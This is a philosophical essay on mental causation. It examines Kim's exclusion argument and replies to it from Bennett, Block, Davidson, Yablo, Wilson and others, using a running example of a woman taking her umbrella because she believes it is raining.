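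Karen Bennett instead divides the problem into five claims, stating separately that our actions are not systematically overdetermined. Denying that claim is one more way to escape the problem. Every deliberate movement would then have two independent sufficient causes, like a death by firing squad. Hardly anyone finds that attractive, since it would mean that each time the woman reached for anything, two separate causes were each enough to move her hand.

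Kim drops Non-Reductionism. According to *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (Mendola, 2022), the argument concludes that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties. Kim thinks beliefs and desires can meet this condition. On Block's reading of him, a word like "belief" works as a description that picks out whichever physical property plays a certain role, such as making people who want to stay dry reach for umbrellas. In the woman, that property is neural and has all its usual effects. But Kim doesn't think a description of what pain does can capture how it feels, so the feeling remains distinct from the brain state and has no effects. Similarly, if the woman hates the feeling of wet socks, that feeling can't move her hand, though the neural side of her dislike can.

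Reduction also creates a problem for the belief. Kim wrote in 1992 that if pain in Martians depended on quite different wiring from ours, we should not expect a law about human pain and anxiety to hold for Martians too. He compared "pain" to "jade", a single name for two different minerals. If each realiser of the belief about rain is likewise a different property, states 1 to 4 may have little in common except the name we give them. The reason is no longer redundant in any one case, because it *is* the physical cause, but it is less clear what it explains about the four cases together.

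### Firing squads and brain states

The exclusion principle makes an exception for overdetermination, in which an effect has two separate sufficient causes. Kim argues that mental causation cannot work this way. He imagines a world in which the physical cause, P, is absent. If the belief were a second sufficient cause, he says, it would still produce its physical effect in that world, and closure would fail there.

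Block thinks this is the wrong world to imagine. Suppose Cain strangled Abel. If the brothers had eaten different helpings of the same foods for the previous ten years, their bodies would have been made of different molecules, but Abel would still have died. Similarly, if the woman had not been in state 1, she might well have been in state 2. Her belief would then have a different physical realiser, which is consistent with closure.

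Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, restates a more exact test that she first proposed in 2003. Two causes *m* and *p* overdetermine an effect *e* only if both of these conditionals are true, and not just true because their first halves are impossible:

(*m* and not *p*) □→ *e*

(*p* and not *m*) □→ *e*

"A □→ B" means "if A had been true, B would have been true". In a firing squad, both conditionals are true because either shot would have killed without the other. If two people push a car that neither could move alone, both conditionals are false. If *m* and *p* are the same event under two names, neither can happen without the other, so both conditionals are vacuous.

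Let *m* be the woman's belief, *p* its physical basis and *e* the movement of her hand. If *p* is everything physical that the belief depends on, then *p* can't occur without *m*, and the second conditional is vacuous. If *p* is just a local pattern of firing neurons, it could occur without any belief, for instance in nerve tissue in a dish. But then no hand would move, so the conditional is false. Either way, her movement isn't overdetermined, and physicalists can say that the belief and its physical basis are both sufficient causes.

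Dualists think that only a contingent law connects the brain state with the belief. On their view, the nearest world without the belief is one in which that law fails once and nothing physical changes. Her hand still moves in that world, so the second conditional is true. The test therefore gives physicalists an answer to Kim that dualists cannot use.

Martin Jones suggested a counterexample. Billy and Suzy form a firing squad, and Billy, who stands closer, waits to see Suzy fire before he shoots at the victim. If she hadn't fired, he would have fired into the air. The two bullets hit at the same time, so the death looks overdetermined, yet Billy's firing without Suzy's would not have killed the victim. Bennett answers that the relevant cause is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which would have been enough to kill him without Suzy's shot. One could also compare the two bullets in flight instead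 of the two firings. Either answer seems adequate.

The more serious limitation is that the test is very easy to pass. The woman's complete physical state also guarantees the exact mass of her brain, so that mass doesn't overdetermine the movement of her hand alongside the physical state either. Yet nobody would conclude that she took her umbrella because of her brain's mass. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, is clear that the test is meant to block an argument that beliefs have no effects, not to show that they have them. If the test is right, the sufficiency of P does not make the belief redundant, but we still need some other reason to credit the belief, and not the mass of her brain, with moving her hand.

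### Would causal power drain away?

Suppose P excludes the belief. P is a neural pattern, which supervenes on the biochemistry of her brain, which supervenes on its atomic physics, and so on down to elementary particles. Block argues that if a sufficient cause at one level excludes any cause at the level above, then nothing neural, chemical or atomic has effects either, and only the lowest level has causal power.

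Worse, there may be no lowest level. Block considers it an open question in physics whether particles that now seem elementary divide into smaller parts without end. If they do, every cause is made redundant by a lower-level one and, arguably, nothing causes anything. He imagines a lawyer for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds arguing that the company owes no damages because nobody can know whether cancer ever causes death until physicists settle the question. We would rightly reject this argument, because we already know that cancer kills people, even though physicists haven't settled whether there are smallest particles.

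One of the two replies Kim gave in 1998 is that Socrates's pain and the neural state underlying it are both properties of Socrates. They therefore belong to the same level, and no causal power drains from large things to small ones. Block answers that this only changes the meaning of "level", since causal power could still drain from one of Socrates's properties to another. Kim granted that exclusion within a level remained a problem.

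His better reply is that some properties of a whole are identical to the arrangement of its parts. Being water, for example, is being made of H₂O, so if the H₂O dissolves some salt, the water does too, without being a second cause. If a neural property is identical to a biochemical arrangement in the same way, it keeps its effects. According to Kim, only properties that we cannot identify with such arrangements lose their effects.

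Block objects that many ordinary causal properties have more than one possible composition. Diamond and glass are both rigid, but diamond is a crystal and glass isn't, so rigidity can't be identical to both structures. Kim could say that diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity are two properties. But rigidity also figures in laws of motion, such as the one that explains why leaning on a bicycle makes it turn. On that reply, the bicycle's rigidity would have its effects only as one of these narrower properties, although the same law covers them all.

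Marras and Yli-Vakkuri note that the exclusion argument works just as well for biological or chemical properties that aren't identical to physical ones as it does for mental properties. A biologist who cites a plant's poison as a cause, or a geologist who cites a rock's hardness, would face the same objection if different molecules could make up the poison or the hard rock. These cases don't show which premise is false, but they make the argument seem to impose a demand that few sciences could meet, rather than reveal something about minds in particular. Kim can avoid this only by reducing all such properties to physical ones, and multiple composition makes that difficult.

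### Lizards that eat yorgis

Kim called his ban on two sufficient causes "virtually an analytic truth with not much content", and said that the exclusion problem arises from an ordinary understanding of causation. In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021) tested whether non-philosophers share that understanding. They asked about invented plants and rocks rather than about minds, because many people may not think of the mind as physical.

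Participants imagined being scientists on another planet, where lizards develop "arteritis", a harmless condition of the arteries, from eating plants called yorgis. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the artery linings by bumping into them. Others read that a yorgi may instead consist of pointed beta-molecules, which tear the linings. The question was whether a particular yorgi caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules.

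In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose one answer. If Kim is right about ordinary thinking, they should have favored the molecules when yorgis came in two kinds, because being a yorgi is then distinct from having either kind of molecule. But they chose "because it is a yorgi" more often in that case than when all yorgis were alike.

The second experiment let its 322 participants say that both answers were true. Most of those who agreed that a yorgi (or, in the other story, a rock) is nothing more than its particles chose "both", even when there were two possible compositions. The share was 55% when they were asked what "made the difference", 70% when asked what caused the effect, and 77% when asked what "physically produced" it. Kim thinks of causation as production, so the last wording should have favoured his view most.

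A third experiment, with 218 participants, is especially useful here because the effect also came in two kinds. Alpha-yorgis stretched the artery linings and beta-yorgis made tiny holes in them, and both conditions counted as arteritis. A lizard ate a beta-yorgi and developed holes in its artery linings. The table gives the answers of participants who read about both kinds of yorgi and agreed that yorgis are nothing more than their molecules. It shows the range across the three wordings.

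| What was responsible? | For the arteritis | For the tiny holes |
|---|---|---|
| Both being a yorgi and its molecules | 52–65% | 24–35% |
| Only its molecules | 16–30% | 64–71% |
| Only being a yorgi | 6–20% | 0–8% |

Blanchard and colleagues read the last column as some support for Kim's ban on two causes when the effect is low-level. A simpler explanation is that being a yorgi isn't sufficient for holes, because alpha-yorgis don't make any. People could therefore reject it as a cause of the holes without thinking that one sufficient cause excludes another.

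The participants were Americans recruited online, and each story had only two possible compositions, with every mechanism spelled out. Beliefs have far more realisers, and nobody can describe how each one works. A survey also can't show that the exclusion principle is false, since most people could be wrong about causation. But Kim presented the principle as close to obvious, and if most people readily accept two causes where it allows only one, he needs to argue for it.

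The third experiment also bears on the first stage of his argument, that a cause produces a higher-level effect only by producing its realiser. Many participants seem to disagree, since they counted being a yorgi as a cause of the arteritis but not of the holes that made it up. If they are right, the woman's belief could have made her take the umbrella without making her end up in *c* rather than *a*.

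## Do reasons and physical causes answer different questions?

The exclusion argument assumes that the woman's belief and her brain state would play the same role in explaining her action. A popular reply is that a reason makes sense of an action, while a physical cause brings about a movement. *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz, 2017) traces this reply to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who called reasons and causes "two different orders of things". By the early 1960s, Wittgenstein's followers had made it the usual view among philosophers of action. On their view, someone who asks why the woman took her umbrella wants to know why taking it seemed worthwhile to her, and facts about her neurons don't answer that question.

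### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson overturned that consensus in 1963 with a paper that now opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He observed that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman's umbrella was a present from her mother, who would be pleased to see her carrying it. The rain and her mother's pleasure both make sense of taking the umbrella. But if she took it this morning only because of the rain, "she took it to please her mother" is false. Davidson challenged his opponents to say what "because" means in "she took it because it was raining", if it doesn't mean that this reason caused her to act.

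We can be wrong about our own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles to get him out of the way but believes the motive is to spare him pain.

Wittgenstein's followers had argued that a reason can't be a cause because it only redescribes the action, whereas a cause and its effect must be two separate things. Davidson replied that we often describe events by their causes. When we call an injury a burn, we say that heat caused it, but the heat and the injury are still separate events. He also pointed out that one action can have many descriptions. If I flip a switch, turn on the light and unknowingly alert a prowler, I have done one thing, but my wanting light explains it only when it is described as flipping the switch, not as alerting the prowler.

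However, a desire can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. In one of Davidson's later examples, Oedipus is hurrying along a road to kill his father when an old man blocks his way. He kills the old man to get past, and the old man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused him to kill the old man, but it wasn't his reason for doing so. To be his reason, the desire has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could fully spell out what that way is.

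### One event under two descriptions

If reasons are causes, they must fit among the physical causes. Davidson's answer, in a 1970 paper, starts from three claims that seem to conflict. The first is that mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

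Suppose the woman's noticing the rain caused her hand to move. A strict law must cover the two events, and since no strict law uses mental terms, it must be a physical law. A physical law can cover her noticing the rain only if that event also has a physical description, so it is a physical event. Philosophers call this position anomalous monism ("anomalous" here means "not subject to laws").

A law can cover two events without using the words we normally use for them. Davidson's example is a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law relates events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13, and a strict law relating hurricanes to catastrophes is hardly more likely. The precise laws that cover these events use other terms, such as pressure and heat.

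Davidson's case against strict laws linking mind and body rests on how we find out what people think. Suppose we try to say, without using any mental terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We might say that he answers "Yes" when asked. But that shows what he believes only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it, and these conditions are themselves mental. We also have to interpret each belief in light of his other beliefs and desires, and we try to find him reasonably consistent. Physics has no counterpart to this demand for rationality. Davidson admits that this argument isn't a proof.

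If he is right, someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to explain the woman's decision to take her umbrella when it is described as a decision rather than as a physical event. This gives reasons some independence from physics without adding any non-physical causes.

But this independence is fragile. As Moore notes in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, many philosophers think events have their effects because of some of their properties and not others, just as the singer's shriek broke the glass because of its pitch and not its meaning. If strict laws cover the woman's noticing the rain only under its physical description, then it seems to move her hand only because of its physical properties, and the fact that it is about rain matters no more than the shriek's meaning did.

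Davidson could reply that this misunderstands causation, which on his view is a relation between events however we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* stresses his view that the choice of description affects whether we have explained something, but not whether one event caused another. That protects the belief's status as a cause, but we still need to show that describing it as a belief explains the action. "The event reported on page 5" also picks out the cause of the catastrophe, but the fact that the event was reported there doesn't explain why the catastrophe happened.

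Davidson can point out that there are rough generalisations about people who believe it is raining, and no useful ones about events reported on page 5 of a newspaper. But he says such generalisations serve as evidence that some strict law, stated in quite different terms, covers the case. "She believed it was raining" is then much like "she was in a low state" in the toy world, because it reliably indicates that a cause was present but doesn't explain how the cause worked.

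### Explaining actions by their goals

Others have tried to meet Davidson's challenge without treating reasons as causes. One of the most developed attempts is Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005), which Stoutland discusses in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. A teleological explanation cites the goal of some behaviour rather than an earlier state that caused it. For example, Joan went to the kitchen *in order to* get a glass of wine. Sehon thinks such explanations depend on two principles: agents act in ways that suit their goals, and their goals have some value from their point of view. He allows that cats meet these conditions, but he thinks wasps do not and that causes alone can explain their behaviour.

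Sehon identifies the goal a person acted on by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a woman took an umbrella, either to stay dry or to please her mother. She was trying to stay dry if she would have taken an umbrella that kept her dry but annoyed her mother, and left one that pleased her mother but leaked. Sehon holds that these facts about what she would have done depend on her purposes and not on causes.

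In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru compares this with other non-causal answers using the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, meeting Carol and meeting Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. George Wilson, like Sehon, says that meeting Carol was the purpose of the trip, and that this isn't a causal fact about it. Carl Ginet says that as Amelie travels, she intends to meet Carol by travelling, and that this intention picks out her reason whether or not it causes her to go. Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro say that an agent's reason is whatever makes the best sense of the action. Capraru objects that this makes people out to be more rational than they are, since someone who procrastinates often has a good reason to do something else but acts on a worse one.

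Capraru accepts that Wilson, Sehon and Ginet have plausible answers to Davidson. But another of Capraru's examples shows that questions about what someone would have done can mislead. A man goes to the supermarket for cheap avocados. He is also running out of yoghurt, but he never thinks of it because he has already decided to go for the avocados. If the avocado offer had been cancelled, he would have checked his list, seen the yoghurt and gone anyway. So the avocados were his reason for going, even though he would have gone without the offer. Capraru uses the example against a different theory, but it is also a problem for any simple version of Sehon's test. Sehon could ask about more circumstances, including ones in which the man has plenty of yoghurt. Theories that define causation by what would have happened without the cause face the same problem with back-up causes, so the problem is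 not unique to explanation by goals.

Stoutland objects that many reasons aren't goals. If I wave at a friend because she waved at me, I am responding to something that has already happened, and I needn't be trying to achieve anything further. Sehon might say that I was trying to wave. Stoutland answers that this only describes what I did, and that her wave explains why I did it. That seems right, and it means that explanation by goals fits the umbrella example well enough but can't be the whole of explanation by reasons.

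### Causes in the background

A subtler proposal accepts that reasons have causal features but denies that these features explain actions. In *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, O'Brien (2018) examines what people take for granted when they ask for or give an agent's reason. She argues that in these exchanges the rational features of the agent's mental states explain the action, while their causal features are only presupposed. She concludes that explanation by reasons is not a kind of causal explanation, which would require the causal features to help explain the action.

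This fits many ordinary conversations. Someone who asks the woman why she took her umbrella probably already assumes that something on her mind led her to take it, and wants to know what it was. But Davidson's challenge is about a less usual question. Suppose the questioner knows about the rain and about the woman's mother, understands how each would make sense of taking the umbrella, and asks which of them it was. From the answer, the questioner learns only which reason actually led to the action, and it is hard to see how to explain that without causation.

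An explanation also fails if something it presupposes is false. "He stopped smoking because of his cough" fails if he never smoked. In the same way, an explanation that presupposes that the belief had effects fails if the exclusion argument shows that it had none. So even if O'Brien is right about what kind of explanation this is, the exclusion argument still threatens it.

### Would rational behaviour be a coincidence?

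Capraru's main objection to the non-causal accounts concerns the overall pattern of people's actions. People do what they have reason to do often enough that knowing their reasons lets us predict their actions much better than chance. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like a staggering coincidence. Ginet, for example, has to explain why people so often do what will satisfy their desires if those desires don't influence what they do.

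Wilson says it is a fundamental fact about agency that a person with no aim in view won't even try to act. Capraru points out that the reverse connection also needs explaining, namely that people would probably do something else if they had strong enough reasons to. This isn't true by definition, as procrastinators show, and the connection seems to have causes of its own. For example, someone who is short of sleep may eat a whole pie meant for the evening's guests, but behave sensibly again after a good night's sleep.

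A non-causal theorist could say that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions "in the light of" their reasons. Capraru replies that "in the light of" is a metaphor. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons are causes after all. If it doesn't, the same coincidence arises one step earlier, between reasons and intentions. Sehon worries instead that the physical histories behind purposeful actions have nothing in common that can be identified in physical terms. But the same is true of natural selection, which works through many different physical processes, and nobody concludes from this that it isn't causal.

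Another reply is that something else causes both the reason and the action. In Leibniz's version, God arranged at the beginning for the two to run in parallel, which is a lot to assume. Capraru also considers a more immediate common cause that cognitive science might one day discover, and concedes that this would solve the problem.

A physicalist can explain why the belief and the movement go together without waiting for cognitive science. The brain state that realises the woman's belief that it is raining guarantees that she has the belief, though strictly it doesn't cause it, and it also causes her hand to move. So it is no coincidence that the belief and the movement go together, even if the belief itself does nothing. Why brains should be wired this way is a further question, but it arises for everyone. The coincidence argument is therefore strong against those who want to keep causes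 out of the explanation of action altogether, but not against Kim, who can explain the match between reasons and actions by the brain states.

### Movements for physics, actions for reasons

Perhaps reasons and physical causes explain different things. A doctor taps Monique's knee and her leg swings up and hits him. On another occasion she kicks him on purpose. Her leg rises both times, but only the kick is an action. Moore suggests that a neuroscientist could even produce exactly the same movement as the kick by stimulating her brain. Physics might then explain why her leg rises, while her reason explains why she kicks.

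Moore examines versions of this idea from Lei Zhong (2014) and Tuomas Pernu (2016), who hold that mental properties cause other mental properties but not physical ones. On their view, something is a cause only if the effect would occur with it present and would not occur with it absent. They also count situations with a slightly different realiser as being as close to the actual situation as it is to itself. Without this assumption, "if she had believed it was raining, she would have ended up in *c*" would be true simply because she did believe it and did end up there.

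The toy world shows how the tests come out.

| Effect | If she had believed it was raining, would it have occurred? | If she had not, would it have failed to occur? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | Yes: states 1 to 4 all lead to taking it | Yes: states 5 to 8 all lead to leaving it |
| She ends up in *c* | No: from state 2 she would have ended up in *a* | Yes: states 5 to 8 never lead to *c* |

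Her belief therefore causes her to take the umbrella, but it does not cause *c*. Since *c* has only physical causes, this account does not violate Kim's ban on two sufficient causes.

Moore notes a dispute over the tests. Some philosophers think that imagining away a realiser means removing it without replacing it, and on that approach the mental state would disappear too. But even if Zhong and Pernu are right about this, their tests don't separate mental effects from physical ones. "Her fingers close round the handle" is a purely physical description, yet it passes both tests, as "she takes the umbrella" does, because it is coarse enough to cover all of *a* to *d*. Zhong partly allows for this by including behaviour among the things that mental properties cause. In 2019 he went further and gave up causal closure, so that mental causes could have physical effects as well.

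### Sunburn, banknotes and marble

The first stage of Kim's argument challenges even the limited claim that beliefs cause decisions. The present realiser of a mental state seems to make an earlier mental cause unnecessary. Kim calls the underlying thought "Edwards's dictum", after Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who thought that God creates the world afresh at every moment. Similarly, in a cartoon, the lines on the page are enough to make a picture of Bugs Bunny eating a carrot, whatever was in the previous frame.

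Moore objects to the dictum much as Block did to the exclusion principle, because it would leave no causes except at the lowest physical level. The arrangement of the marble completely determines the present shape of Michelangelo's *David*, but Michelangelo still carved it.

Moore then offers a repair from the theory of action. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from a tanning lamp is not a sunburn. Most philosophers of action since Davidson have thought that a movement likewise counts as an action only if the agent's reasons caused it. If so, the position of Monique's leg can't by itself make it true that she is kicking the doctor. Her intention must also have helped cause the movement, so the realiser in her leg doesn't make the intention unnecessary.

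This seems to conflict with supervenience, since two movements could be physically alike although only one was an action. Moore suggests several ways round this. The simplest is to say that the physical facts an action depends on aren't all in the body at that moment. For example, the same skin damage could be a burn from the sun or from a lamp, depending on its history.

The repair works against Edwards's dictum, but it has two limits. First, it suits actions better than decisions. A burn can't be a sunburn without the sun, but the woman could have decided to take her umbrella without believing that it was raining, or perhaps for no reason at all. The second and more serious limit is that the history includes both Monique's intention and the brain state that realised it. On Moore's repair, her movement is a kick only if the intention caused it, but Kim would say that only the brain state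 caused anything. We can't settle this disagreement by defining action, because if Kim is right, either there are no actions in this sense or a movement only has to be caused by the right kind of brain state to be one.

### Where the questions really differ

The statue does show how two explanations can avoid competing. "What gives the marble this shape now?" and "How did it come to have this shape?" are different questions, and a complete answer to one does not answer the other. This supports Block's reply to Kim that an intention can have an earlier cause as well as a present physical basis.

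But if we ask how the woman came to have her intention, we can cite either her belief or the earlier brain state P, which realised that belief. The reason and the physical cause then answer the same question. Kim's original principle of explanatory exclusion would allow both answers, because the belief depends on P, but it wouldn't explain what the belief adds.

P doesn't answer the question of what she saw in taking the umbrella. "It would keep her dry" does, and neuroscience offers no competing answer. But "it would please her mother" is an equally good answer to the question of what counted in favour of taking it, and she didn't take it for that reason. Anyone who says that she took it *because* it was raining has to explain what her belief had to do with her fingers closing round the handle, when P was already enough to close them.

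## Can a reason share the causal work of the brain state that realises it?

Perhaps the woman's belief and the brain state P are so closely connected that both can cause her fingers to close, just as a man and his arms can both lift a piano. Several philosophers have defended this idea, though they disagree about how close the connection is.

Such a defence must show both that the belief has effects, so that P doesn't exclude it, and that citing the belief explains something that citing P does not. The first doesn't establish the second. If the man who carried a piano upstairs is the tallest man in Leeds, then the tallest man in Leeds carried a piano upstairs, but his being the tallest doesn't explain how it got there.

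### If the belief is the brain state

The closest possible connection is identity. Identity theorists hold that having a certain pain or belief is the same thing as having a certain neural property. Their stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. If the woman's belief is P, then the belief and P are a single cause of her hand moving, just as water and H₂O in Kim's example are a single cause of salt dissolving.

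Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, complains that identifying mental states with physical ones "runs away" from the traditional problem of how mental states could have effects while being different from physical states. But if they are identical, that problem doesn't arise. The real difficulty is whether the identity holds, because if pain is the firing of C-fibres, a creature without C-fibres can't be in pain, even if it writhes.

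David Lewis replied in 1980 that the identities hold species by species. Like Kim, he thought that "pain" picks out whatever state has a certain causal role, and he allowed that state to differ between populations, much as "the capital" picks out Paris in France and Rome in Italy. The state might be the firing of C-fibres in humans and something different in Martians.

Even a species may be too large a group for matching each belief to a single brain state, since the four realisers in the toy world all belong to one woman on one morning. If her belief were identical to whichever of these states she is in, she would have a different belief whenever a molecule moved. An identity theorist would do better to identify the belief with a coarser neural property, such as a pattern of firing that states 1 to 4 share and states 5 to 8 lack. C-fibre firing is already coarse in this way, since no two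 firings match molecule for molecule. Whether every belief has its own neural pattern is an empirical question.

If there is such a pattern, the belief is identical to it and so has all the pattern's effects. The belief also explains why she takes the umbrella rather than leaving it, and does so more simply than state 1. The neural pattern explains this equally well, so although identity keeps the belief from being excluded as a cause, the belief explains nothing that the pattern doesn't.

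Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, doubts that Lewis's version achieves even that much. Humans could have evolved so that a different neural state did the job of pain, so it makes sense to ask whether a state makes someone wince because of its physical property or because it does that job. Lewis thought that pains are essentially firings of neurons, or something more physical still, and are pains only accidentally. If he is right, a neural state happens to be a pain in much the same way that a man happens to be the tallest in Leeds.

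### Red and scarlet

Yablo's own proposal, first published in 1992, uses a relation slightly weaker than identity. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*, because to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way. Anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing may be crimson instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* distinguishes this relation from two similar ones. Scarlet isn't red plus a separate ingredient, and red isn't a set of unrelated alternatives, as "red or round" is.

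A driver who stops at a scarlet light stops at a red one, and the light's being scarlet doesn't make its being red irrelevant. Yablo thinks P is similarly a specific way of having the belief. He calls the belief a part of P, in the unusual sense that being in P requires everything that having the belief does and more. In the same sense, Socrates's drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, although both happen at the same time and place. A whole doesn't prevent its parts from having effects, so on this view P doesn't prevent the belief from having effects.

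Yablo thinks that mental states would have no effects if neural states were literally more basic and mental states depended on them. He therefore treats talk of a "lower level" as a metaphor. That is awkward for nonreductive physicalists, who usually say that the mental depends wholly on the physical. The mental still supervenes on the physical, though, because a neural state can guarantee a mental state in the way that being scarlet guarantees being red.

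Critics have found two main differences between beliefs and colours. First, scarlet and crimson differ in colour, but two realisers of a belief need not differ in any mental respect. In states 1 and 2, the woman believes the same thing with the same confidence. Second, a determinable leaves something unspecified that its determinates specify. Eric Funkhouser points out that a belief could be completely specific in its content and in how confidently someone holds it. There would then be nothing about it *as a belief* left for the brain state to specify.

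Jessica Wilson replied in 2009 with an example from colour science. Two surfaces can match in hue, saturation and brightness and still differ physically in a way that a physicist might count as a difference in colour. So a property that is fully specific for one science may not be for another, and a belief that is fully specific for psychology might still have more specific neural forms. This keeps the model consistent, but it stretches the comparison with colour. The way a surface reflects light clearly bears on its colour, but it is much less obvious that the position of one molecule in the woman's brain is a further respect in which her *belief* can vary.

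Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show that the belief explains anything. Scarlet is a determinate of *coloured* as well as of red. Being coloured doesn't compete with being scarlet either, but it doesn't explain why the driver stopped, since she drives through green lights. "Because it was red" is a good explanation because she would have stopped at a crimson light but not at a green one. Yablo covers this with a separate principle, that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Without that principle, his model protects the belief from exclusion but gives us no reason to cite the belief rather than "she had some mental state or other".

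### Feelings as the finer detail

Coleman (2025), in *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship*, raises a different problem for Wilson's reply. Funkhouser distinguishes kinds of property by the dimensions along which they vary. Colour, for example, varies in hue, saturation and brightness, while mass does not. Suppose a pain varies both in how it feels and in its neural details. A rock's properties vary only in physical ways. By Funkhouser's standard, the pain is then a different kind of property from the rock's, and it is hard to see why a physicalist should call it physical. A physicalist could reply that the rock's properties also have a felt dimension, but few want to say that.

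Coleman proposes reversing Yablo's relation, so that feelings are the determinates and the physical properties that science describes are the determinables. Physics would describe what is in the brain only in outline, as "triangular" describes a shape, and the feeling would complete the description, as "isosceles" does. In Frank Jackson's story, Mary is a scientist who knows all the physics of seeing red but has never seen colours. Coleman's proposal would explain why she can't work out what seeing red is like, just as nobody can work out that a shape is isosceles from being told that it is a triangle.

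On this proposal, feelings such as that of wet socks would have effects, which they lack on Kim's view. For Coleman, the feeling is the fully specific form of the brain property that helps to move her hand, and everyone agrees that fully specific properties have effects if any properties do. On one version of the view, two brains could match in every respect that physics describes and still differ in feeling. The physical world would remain causally closed only because Coleman counts feelings as physical too.

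This proposal is poorly suited to explaining actions by reasons, however. It is a theory of feelings, and the belief that it is raining may not feel like anything. Coleman also concedes that it gives up multiple realisation and the explanatory advantage that Yablo claimed for mental causes. If a feeling is more specific than the neural property, it may help to explain exactly how her hand moved. But it doesn't help to explain why she took the umbrella if the neural property already settled whether she would.

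### A list of shared powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson have used causal powers to develop a looser relation than identity. A property's causal powers are what it enables or disposes a thing to do in the right circumstances. Being knife-shaped, for instance, gives a thing the power to cut bread if it is also hard enough. On their view, a mental property's powers are a proper subset of its realiser's, so the realiser has all of them and more.

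The table lists some powers that the woman's reason (her belief together with her wish to stay dry) and two of its realisers might have in the toy world.

| Power | Her reason | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make her take the umbrella | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To make her say "yes" if someone asks whether it is raining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To bring about *c*, with its tighter grip | No | Yes | No |
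| To bring about *a*, with its looser grip | No | No | Yes |
| To set off one particular electrode on her scalp | No | Yes | No |

Her reason has two of the four powers listed for state 1. When she takes the umbrella, a single power operates, and it belongs to both the reason and state 1. Bennett compares this to two people who both pay a bridge toll with one five-dollar bill from their shared piggybank, without either of them paying twice.

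Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, argues that realisers must have all the powers of what they realise. The argument assumes that a property has a power just when the laws of nature ensure that everything with the property has that power. Without the reference to laws, being yellow would have the power to squirt mustard if a mustard bottle were the only yellow thing left in the world. Suppose that pain gives people the power to cry. Then the laws ensure that everyone in pain has that power. If the firing of C-fibres realises pain, the laws also ensure that everyone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. So the laws ensure that everyone whose C-fibres are firing has the power to cry, which means that the firing of C-fibres has that power too. The same reasoning applies to any other power of pain.

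Derk Pereboom disagrees, holding that the realiser's powers make up the mental property's powers without being the same powers. But even if Baysan is right, the argument assumes that pain has powers. Baysan restricts the assumption about powers to properties that have effects, because people who share a property without effects might all be able to do something thanks to another property they share. Kim would say that the woman's belief is a property without effects, and Baysan's argument doesn't rule this out. It shows only where the belief's powers must come from if it has any.

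On the subset view, a reason has no power that its realiser lacks, and Wilson accepts this. But the reason can pick out some of the realiser's powers. Someone who hears that the woman was in state 1 learns that she was in a state with many powers, but not which of them mattered. "She believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry" picks out the powers that all four realisers share, including the one that made her take the umbrella. This improves the explanation, but "she was in a low state" picks out the same powers.

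Kim has suggested that Shoemaker's view is really a form of identity theory. Yates (2012) explains in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion* how it could become one. If P includes a simpler physical property with exactly the powers that the belief has, we could identify the belief with that property.

### What it costs to share a power

Bennett (2024) argues that the subset view requires a stronger commitment than it appears to, because it works only if the belief and P literally share powers. She considers two weaker claims and finds that neither rules out overdetermination. The first is only that the belief has *fewer* powers than P. A rock has fewer powers than a phone, which can call a taxi, but a rock and a phone thrown at a window together can still overdetermine its breaking. The second is that the belief has fewer powers than P and that each of them is *exactly like*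 one of P's. If Billy and Suzy stand five feet apart and throw two indistinguishable rocks at the same spot, their throws have almost exactly similar powers, but there are still two sufficient causes.

So the belief's power to make her take the umbrella has to be the very same power as P's. That makes sense only if we can count individual powers and tell them apart, like "pebbles in a bucket", as Bennett puts it. Wilson says that her talk of powers is just shorthand for what having a property contributes to an effect. Bennett doubts that Wilson can mean only this and still claim that the belief and P share a single power. The doubt seems justified, because if "power" is only shorthand for a contribution, we are back to asking whether the belief and P make one contribution or two. Bennett doesn't claim to have refuted the view. Its defenders can still accept that powers are countable things,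 and take on that further metaphysical commitment.

She also points out that Wilson never argues that beliefs have powers. Wilson defines the properties she is discussing as having some powers, so anyone who doubts that beliefs have effects will doubt that beliefs fit the definition. This matters when we compare the woman's belief with the exact mass of her brain. Bennett's own test for overdetermination can't explain why the belief moved her hand and the mass did not. A defender of the subset view can say that the mass lacks the power to make her take an umbrella, but only if we already know which properties have that power.

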